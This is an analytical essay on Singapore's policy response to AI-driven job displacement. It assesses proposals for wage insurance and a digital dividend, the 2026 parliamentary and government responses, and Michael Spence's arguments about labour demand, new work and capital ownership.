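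Workers in the American study's approved group had also earned less, averaging about US$45,000 a year before losing their jobs, against roughly US$66,000 for the Singapore analyst, and only 17 per cent had a college degree. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied with education, which is mildly encouraging. But their method measures the effect at age 50, so the result fits Khanna's 50-year-old engineer well but fits a 35-year-old analyst less well, because a younger person has more to lose by settling for the wrong job.

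The claim that the scheme pays for itself applies least well to Singapore. Part of the American saving came from lower unemployment benefits, but Singapore pays no such benefit to an analyst on S$7,000, so it would have to recover the cost through tax. If wage insurance brought the analyst back to work three months sooner, the extra wages would come to S$15,000. The top-up would cost S$24,000, so even taxing those wages at 100 per cent wouldn't cover it.

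That calculation overstates the cost of the scheme as a whole, because some insured people would find jobs at their old pay and receive nothing. In the United States, many eligible workers never drew a payment, and those who did received about US$5,600 on average. The American result is no reason to expect a Singapore scheme to be free, but the scheme might be worth having even if it cost money, as most insurance does.

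An uncapped scheme would also pay high earners the most. A banker whose pay fell from S$20,000 a month to S$12,000 would collect S$96,000 over two years, four times as much as the analyst. Khanna's phrase "uncapped by income" may mean only that nobody earns too much to qualify. The scheme could then still cap the payments themselves, which would keep the analyst eligible at a much lower cost.

Employers might take advantage too. If a company knows that the state will cover half of any pay cut, it can offer less and still fill the post, so part of the subsidy goes to the company. American employers had little chance to do this, because fewer than 0.3 per cent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible and employers didn't know which ones. If every retrenched professional in Singapore qualified, employers would soon know who was covered. Hyman and colleagues caution that their cost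 estimate leaves out such effects, which would matter in a much larger programme. Insured jobseekers might also get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people.

Another worry is that people will settle for too little. An offer of S$5,000 is easier to accept when the top-up brings it to S$6,000. The top-up also shrinks as the new wage rises, so persuading an employer to pay S$5,500 instead of S$5,000 leaves the analyst only S$250 a month better off. But the subsidy also makes any job offer more valuable, which should make people search harder. Employers tend to offer lower wages to people who have been unemployed for a long time, so someone who returns to work early may avoid that decline. Hyman and colleagues found no evidence that eligible workers ended up in lower-paid jobs. This is good evidence against the worry for people of about 50, though few employers had reason to think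 about the scheme they studied.

### The digital dividend

Wage insurance helps only people who lose a job and then take a lower-paid one. The digital dividend would go to every citizen, whether or not AI had affected their work. Khanna argues that if AI produces enormous profits for companies, the public should get a return as well.

Khanna attributes the idea to OpenAI head Sam Altman, the American entrepreneur and former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and the economist David Autor. He says they argue that AI's gains rest on decades of shared human knowledge and publicly funded research. Khanna quotes none of them and cites no speech or paper, so readers can't tell what kind of payment each has in mind or whether they agree.

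Khanna suggests three ways to pay for the dividend: taxes on automation, a share of companies' AI profits, and levies on platforms that deploy AI at scale. Taxes on automation would partly offset the incentive created by the Budget's tax deductions for AI spending, which the same column praises. Profit-sharing avoids this problem but requires identifying which profits come from AI. A bank that uses AI to check loan applications, for example, has no separate account of what the AI earned. Levies on platforms would be easier to collect, though the platforms might pass the cost on to their customers.

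The same difficulty weakens the comparison with Alaska. Khanna writes that the state's Permanent Fund pays residents a share of oil revenues each year, and that Singapore could pioneer a "technology dividend" along the same lines. Oil is easy to identify and measure, and a state with oil in the ground has an obvious claim to some of the proceeds. Income from AI is scattered across many businesses, and much of it goes to companies based in other countries. Alaska is a useful model for how to pay a dividend, but not for how to raise the money. (Giving citizens a stake in capital, which comes up in Khanna's June 2026 column on the economist Michael Spence, is a related idea.)

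In May 2026 Gerald Giam of the opposition Workers' Party suggested an amount when he proposed a "national AI equity fund", which would pay every adult citizen S$500 a year, rising over time, with money from companies that benefit greatly from AI. *Parliament supports motion on 'no jobless growth' amid AI disruption* (Koh and Goh, 2026) quotes him as calling the sum "modest by design". Over two years the displaced analyst would get S$1,000 from the fund, compared with S$24,000 from wage insurance. Every million recipients would cost S$500 million a year. The fund is a weak way to protect people who lose their jobs, because most of the money would go to people who haven't. Fairness is a better justification, and it is the one Giam gave.

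### What the government has done since

Giam made the proposal in a parliamentary debate on a motion by Ng Chee Meng, the labour chief, who called for an AI transition without "jobless growth". Andre Low, another opposition member, asked for redundancy insurance with no income ceiling. Like Khanna, Low wants to include well-paid workers, but his insurance would cover the loss of a job, whereas Khanna's would compensate people who move to a lower-paid one.

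Tan See Leng, then manpower minister, rejected both opposition proposals. In the *Response Speech at Motion “An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition with No Jobless Growth”*, Tan described them as a settlement that treats mass displacement as inevitable, and said that Singapore's tradition was to invest in people rather than compensate them. Tan also cited data showing that about three in ten firms had adopted AI, and that only about 6 per cent of those had reduced headcount. Tan agreed, however, to study Ng's request to raise the income limit for Jobseeker Support.

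Tan's objection applies less well to wage insurance, which goes only to people who have found work. Khanna and Tan disagree more seriously about how quickly people should take a new job. Khanna wants to reward a quick return, while Tan said that Jobseeker Support gives people money so that they "do not rush into the first available job". Taking a job too soon can waste a professional's skills, but careers can also suffer if the search goes on too long. A country could sensibly pay for a few months of searching and then top up people's wages if they have to accept lower pay.

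The Economic Strategy Review, a government-commissioned exercise by committees from business, unions and the community, came close to recommending wage insurance. Its final report, published in June 2026, recommends extending Jobseeker Support to more professionals, managers and executives. It says some people will have to accept lower pay when they change roles, and asks the government to study ways to "smoothen income loss during transitions". Wage insurance would fit that description, though the recommendation doesn't name it and a training allowance would fit too.

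The review's figures support some of Khanna's concern. Retrenchments among professionals, managers, executives and technicians rose to 10.1 per 1,000 resident employees in 2025, compared with an average of 8.0 between 2015 and 2019. A little over half of all retrenched residents were back in work six months later. The review also calls for better pay and conditions in early childhood education and allied health, two of the areas where Khanna hoped displaced workers would go. It is more cautious than Khanna about sharing the gains from AI, and suggests the government consider structural changes if disruption is worse than expected.

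Sue-Ann Tan (2026) reported in *Economic review wraps up with call for Singapore to adapt faster* that the government would study the recommendations. In August, Dinesh Vasu Dash, a minister of state for manpower, turned down another opposition request, this time for unemployment insurance funded by premiums. He said in the *Speech by MOS Dinesh Vasu Dash at Response to WP Motion* that the government would look at strengthening Jobseeker Support instead of creating a new mechanism.

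Dash also gave figures for the Career Conversion Programmes, through which Singapore already subsidises the salaries of mid-career workers by paying the employers who retrain them. About nine in ten participants were still employed two years after starting, and about six in ten earned more than before. These are good results, though they may exclude people whom no employer would take on. About four in ten participants did not earn more, and wage insurance would help those whose pay had fallen.

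The emphasis on training continued into the autumn. In October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised to protect workers but not every job, as Devaraj (2026) reported in *S’pore to ensure gains from AI rollout are shared widely*. A few days later Wong called reskilling the harder but more sustainable path, according to AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption the harder but more sustainable* (2026). Later that month the government extended mid-career training support to 140 more programmes, as CNA's *SkillsFuture mid-career support to cover 140 more training programmes* (2026) reported.

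Jasmin Lau, the acting manpower minister, said in November that more retrenched workers could qualify for Jobseeker Support and receive it for longer, according to CNA's *More support for retrenched workers, longer training stints for fresh grads* (2026). Zaidi (2026) reported in *Jobseeker support measures must evolve with workers' needs* that details would come soon. Depending on the new income limit, the analyst might then get money while looking for work, but the changes under discussion would not top up the S$5,000 salary afterwards.

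## June 2026: Michael Spence on AI and the demand for labour

Wage insurance only helps people who find another job, so Khanna's proposal assumes there will be enough jobs. In *Now you see it, now you don't*, Khanna (2026) interviewed Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics and former dean of Stanford Business School, about AI's economic effects. Spence also advises Google and several large investment firms, so he knows the industry well but is not fully independent of it.

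The article, published on 4 June, is mostly Khanna's paraphrase with short quotations from Spence, and it isn't always obvious whose view a sentence gives. Spence says AI investment is "a little bit" of a bubble. Khanna then describes a dispute between sceptics, who think much of the money is wasted, and optimists, who expect it to pay off in the long run even if early returns disappoint. In a remark that is clearly his own, Khanna adds that history more often favours the optimists. He is referring to returns on investment, so the remark gives little support to his September 2025 forecast that AI would probably create many more jobs. Spence's example is the internet bubble, which left behind Amazon, Google and a revived Apple, but those are the winners, and many investors from that period lost their money.

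### Lower prices and extra demand

Spence objects to a common way of forecasting job losses, which is to add up the tasks AI could do and treat the total as lost work. He calls the exercise worth doing "so long as you don't stop there". According to Khanna, it leaves out the price elasticity of demand, or how much the quantity people buy changes when the price changes. If AI makes legal work cheaper, people may buy more of it, and lawyers may end up as busy as before.

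Khanna's article gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how much the effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand. Suppose AI cuts the labour a legal service needs for each case by 30 per cent. Labour is its only cost, and it passes the whole saving on to clients, so the price also falls 30 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, clients spend the same total amount as before, which now buys 43 per cent more cases. Each case needs 70 per cent of the old labour, so employment stays the same (1.43 × 0.7 ≈ 1). At an elasticity of 0.5, the number of cases rises only 20 per cent and employment falls about 16 per cent. At 1.5, the number of cases rises 71 per cent and employment rises about 20 per cent.

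Real law firms also pay for offices, software and insurance. If *d* is the share of labour saved on each case, *s* is labour's share of the cost and *ε* is the elasticity, then

$$\frac{\text{new employment}}{\text{old employment}} = (1-d)\,(1-sd)^{-\varepsilon}$$

When labour is half the cost, the same 30 per cent saving cuts the price by only 15 per cent. Clients then have much less reason to buy more, so the elasticity must reach about 2.2 to save the same jobs.

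| Elasticity | Employment if labour is the whole cost | Employment if labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | down 16% | down 24% |
| 1.0 | no change | down 18% |
| 1.5 | up 20% | down 11% |
| 2.2 | up 53% | no change |

For small savings, the elasticity needed to protect jobs is roughly one divided by labour's share of the cost. If a firm keeps half the saving as profit, the effect is the same as when labour is half the cost, because the price again falls by only 15 per cent. The fee for the AI would shrink the price cut further.

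Nobody knows these elasticities well for services that AI has only just made cheaper, and they surely differ between customers. A divorcing couple needs only one divorce whatever the price, but a small business that has never paid anyone to read its contracts might start if the price fell. Khanna mentions surgeons who could see more patients with AI's help, which is plausible where there is a waiting list.

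Jobs can also appear in other industries. If the elasticity is 0.5 and labour is the only cost, clients spend 16 per cent less on legal services. Spending the savings on restaurants or home renovation would create work there. Khanna's article includes these ripple effects, which are the main reason a fall in legal employment need not reduce total employment. They may do little for the legal assistant, who would have to start again in a different industry.

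Spence's argument shows that the 2025 forecast is possible, but not that it is likely. It also weakens some of Khanna's own evidence, since the February column inferred who faces the greatest risk directly from the IMF's exposure figures. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's finding that revenue and employment both rose at firms using AI looks like the demand response Spence has in mind, though some of that growth may have come at rivals' expense.

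### Where new jobs have come from

Elasticities describe demand for work that already exists. Khanna's forecast also relies on AI creating new kinds of work, and the best historical evidence on that comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). The US Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles people write on their census forms and updates it every decade. The researchers compared successive editions to find when each title first appeared. "Technician, fingernail" was added in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. They estimate that most Americans now work in specialities introduced since 1940.

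They then compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. If a patent resembled what an occupation produces, such as a method for strengthening fingernails, they counted it as augmentation, which is broader than making an existing worker more productive. If it resembled the tasks workers perform, such as a machine for processing mail, they counted it as automation. A patent could be both. New job titles appeared and employment grew where there was more augmentation. Automation reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. To check whether inventions were causing these changes, the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and the pattern held.

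This is good evidence that technology can create work, but it also shows that nothing guarantees a balance. Over the past four decades automation has reduced demand for labour more than it did before, while augmentation has not raised it any more than before. Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too rough for a firm conclusion on this point. Between 1940 and 1980 much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions, with some in low-paid services. The professions that supplied many of the recent new jobs are among those most exposed to AI.

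*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) examines who gets the new jobs, using job descriptions that Americans wrote in the 1940 and 1950 censuses and in surveys from 2011 to 2023. Younger and better-educated workers were more likely to do new work, and it paid more than similar existing work. This premium was larger for newer specialities and shrank as more people acquired the skills. In his February column, Khanna expected workers who master AI tools to earn premium wages. On this evidence they may, but the premium should shrink as those skills become common.

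The finding about age is hopeful for the graduates in Khanna's 2025 column. If AI follows the old pattern, young people with degrees should benefit first, although so far employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen behind. New work also needs funding. MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* describes how government-backed research and manufacturing during the Second World War produced many new specialities, and Autor expects large investments to keep doing so. If he is right, even an AI bubble could leave behind useful new occupations, though not necessarily in the country where the displaced workers live.

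### The Goldman Sachs estimate

Edwards (2026), in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, reports a January 2026 forecast by Goldman Sachs analysts Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong. They start from the estimate that AI could automate 25 per cent of work hours in the United States, and they expect it to raise labour productivity by 15 per cent. Using the historical relationship between productivity gains and job losses, they estimate that AI will displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs as businesses adopt it.

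They expect unemployment to rise by only about 0.6 percentage points at its peak, or about a million people. Those figures imply a labour force of around 170 million, so 6 to 7 per cent would be 10 to 12 million jobs. The peak is smaller because displacement happens over years and most people find other work in the meantime. If the same number of jobs disappeared in half the time, roughly twice as many people would be looking for work at once, so the forecast is sensitive to how fast AI spreads. It also assumes that people will lose jobs to AI, and find new ones, at roughly the historical rate.

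Briggs and Dong are optimistic about the long run because only 40 per cent of workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago. The figure is close to Autor and colleagues' estimate and probably comes from the same line of research, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. The word "occupations" also overstates the change, because new work is often a new skill within an old trade, as Autor and colleagues note. Solar electricians, for example, have a new speciality, but electricians existed in 1940. Goldman's other examples are more concrete. More than 6 million Americans have computer-related jobs that didn't exist 30 to 40 years ago, and another 8 to 9 million work in areas such as e-commerce, video games and the gig economy.

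The forecast fits Khanna's overall view that job losses will come first and new jobs later. Singapore's trade ministry is now less hopeful than Khanna about the new jobs, judging by Tan See Leng's August remarks, which Liang (2026) reported in *AI will drive Singapore’s economic growth, but may not fuel job creation*.

### Why AI might be different

All of this history involves machines that could do only some kinds of work. When tractors took over farm work, people moved to factories and offices, where tractors were no use. People got the new jobs because they were still the best or cheapest way to do them. An AI model that has learned law, accounting and programming may well learn the next speciality too, perhaps before many people have trained for it. In that case, new kinds of work would keep appearing, but AI would do much of it.

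The economist Wassily Leontief made a version of this argument in 1983, when he compared workers with the horses that tractors had replaced. Cheaper transport and farming greatly increased demand, but engines met it. The same can happen in the legal example. If AI saves 90 per cent of the labour on each case and labour is half the cost, the price falls 45 per cent and the elasticity has to reach about 3.9 to save the jobs, while no elasticity is high enough if AI does all the work.

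Autor and colleagues take this possibility seriously in their 2026 paper, even though their research is the main support for the hopeful view. They describe the economist Daniel Susskind's scenario, in which machines take over more and more tasks and labour's share of income eventually falls to zero. People could in principle still work, but for no more than the cost of renting a machine to do the same job, which might not be enough to live on. As an example of how quickly a single occupation can shrink, the paper cites local telephone operators, whose numbers fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade as American cities adopted mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940.

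There are reasons to expect a milder outcome. Customers may still want a human teacher or nurse even where the law doesn't require one. Labour's share of income has also risen and fallen over the decades, which a steady takeover by machines would not produce. Still, past job creation is weaker evidence about AI than about another machine with a limited range of uses. Manual jobs may not stay safe either. Kok expects "embodied AI" (AI in robots and other physical machines) to help with labour shortages in Singapore, but machines that can fill vacancies could eventually replace workers too.

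### How fast businesses are adopting AI

Spence expects AI to spread through business more slowly than enthusiasts think. People took up ChatGPT quickly, he says, but companies have to change their habits, invent new business models and build systems they trust. He cites a Silicon Valley rule of thumb that people overestimate a new technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

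The Singapore figures from the first half of 2026 support him. The Ministry of Manpower found that adoption was at an early stage, and the numbers Tan See Leng gave Parliament in May imply that less than 2 per cent of all firms had both adopted AI and reduced headcount. These figures can't show whether adoption sped up later in the year. A company that uses a chatbot for emails and one that has reorganised its whole business both count as adopters. A firm can also stop recruiting graduates without reducing headcount.

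AI use has spread less evenly among individuals than Spence suggests. The Straits Times' *The Singaporean workers who feel AI has nothing to do with them* (2026) describes a study of AI inequality among young Singaporeans. One of the researchers, Aaron Lim, struggled for four months to recruit lower-income participants through social workers, while better-off young adults were keen to talk about what they had discovered with AI. This anecdote about recruitment doesn't measure AI use, but it suggests that some workers will be late to learn the tools that Khanna thinks will lead to higher pay.

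Slow adoption gives displaced workers more time to move and governments more time to prepare. It also makes low job losses in 2026 weak evidence about job losses in 2030.

### Gains that national statistics may miss

Gross domestic product (GDP) mainly counts what people pay for. If AI helps a doctor make a better diagnosis for the same fee, patients gain but GDP may not change. GDP also largely misses the value of free services such as search engines and navigation apps. Spence gives the example of a US$1,500 computer, which can do far more today than one sold for the same price twenty years ago. American statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality since the 1980s, so Khanna goes too far when he writes that the data treats the two alike. Adjusting for better medical or legal advice is much harder.

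Weak productivity figures would therefore not prove that AI has had little effect. But jobs are much easier to measure than the quality of advice, so measurement problems can't explain the absence of the new jobs that Khanna forecast. Some of the gains may also come as free time, and Spence jokes that doctors may spend more time on the golf course.

### From wages to capital

Spence worries most about who will receive the income. AI makes the economy more capital-intensive, and if income keeps moving from labour to capital, it will go to people who already own a lot. Khanna notes that the top 10 per cent of Americans hold about two-thirds of net worth, and the bottom half about 2.5 per cent.

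This can happen even if nobody loses a job. In the legal example, where labour makes up half the cost and the elasticity is 2.2, employment and total wages stay the same while the service's revenue grows about 21 per cent. Labour's share of that revenue falls from 50 to 41 per cent, and the rest goes to rent, software and other non-labour costs. The trend predates generative AI, as labour's share of US income fell by about 6 percentage points, or 10 per cent, after the early 2000s, according to Autor and colleagues. Khanna's 2025 argument about jobs and Spence's 2026 argument about inequality could therefore both be right.

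Spence thinks the popular proposal of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, "may not be a bad idea" but is not a solution, because it only guarantees a minimum income. Most people would have just that minimum while a few collected the returns on capital. He wants people to own part of the capital. Governments could take a share of capital returns and redistribute it, which is close to Khanna's digital dividend. More ambitiously, everyone could have a capital account from birth, invested in something like an index fund that follows the whole stock market.

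These ideas differ less than they seem to, because a basic income paid from taxes on capital would also give people a share of the returns. An account has the advantage of gaining value when the market rises, and a later government would probably find it harder to take away than to cut a benefit. But it can also lose value, such as if the AI bubble bursts, and an index fund misses the profits of companies that aren't listed.

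Neither Spence nor Khanna says how large the accounts should be. If the government invested S$10,000 for a baby born today and it grew 5 per cent a year after inflation, the account would hold about S$43,000 at age 30 and earn about S$2,200 a year. To match a salary of S$5,000 a month, it would need to hold S$1.2 million. Accounts from birth also can't replace wage insurance, because they wouldn't help Khanna's 50-year-old engineer, who needs help now. They could reduce inequality in the 2050s.

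### Since the interview

Khanna appears to have published no further column on AI and work by early December 2026. His Straits Times author page lists another AI column from shortly before the interview, *Singapore’s AI pivot will require a very different playbook*, but its summary is about attracting companies, not about workers.

Other Straits Times writers have taken up Spence's concern about who gains. In August, Mihir Sharma used Britain as a warning in *AI can fix productivity. But there’s a cost* (2026). Business investment there was rising, but private-sector wages were growing slowly, and National Health Service pay rises accounted for part of overall wage growth. Sharma wants policymakers to ensure young people and workers in exposed professions share in the productivity gains. Slow wage growth has many possible causes, so Britain is at most an early hint of the shift Spence expects.

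In November 2026, Selena Ling wrote in The Straits Times article *Singapore's economy is booming. Why are workers still anxious?* that Singapore's main risk was an uneven distribution of benefits, not mass unemployment. AI-linked industries such as electronics and precision engineering were pulling well ahead of restaurants and traditional services. Ling wants narrowing that gap to be the priority of the 2027 Budget.
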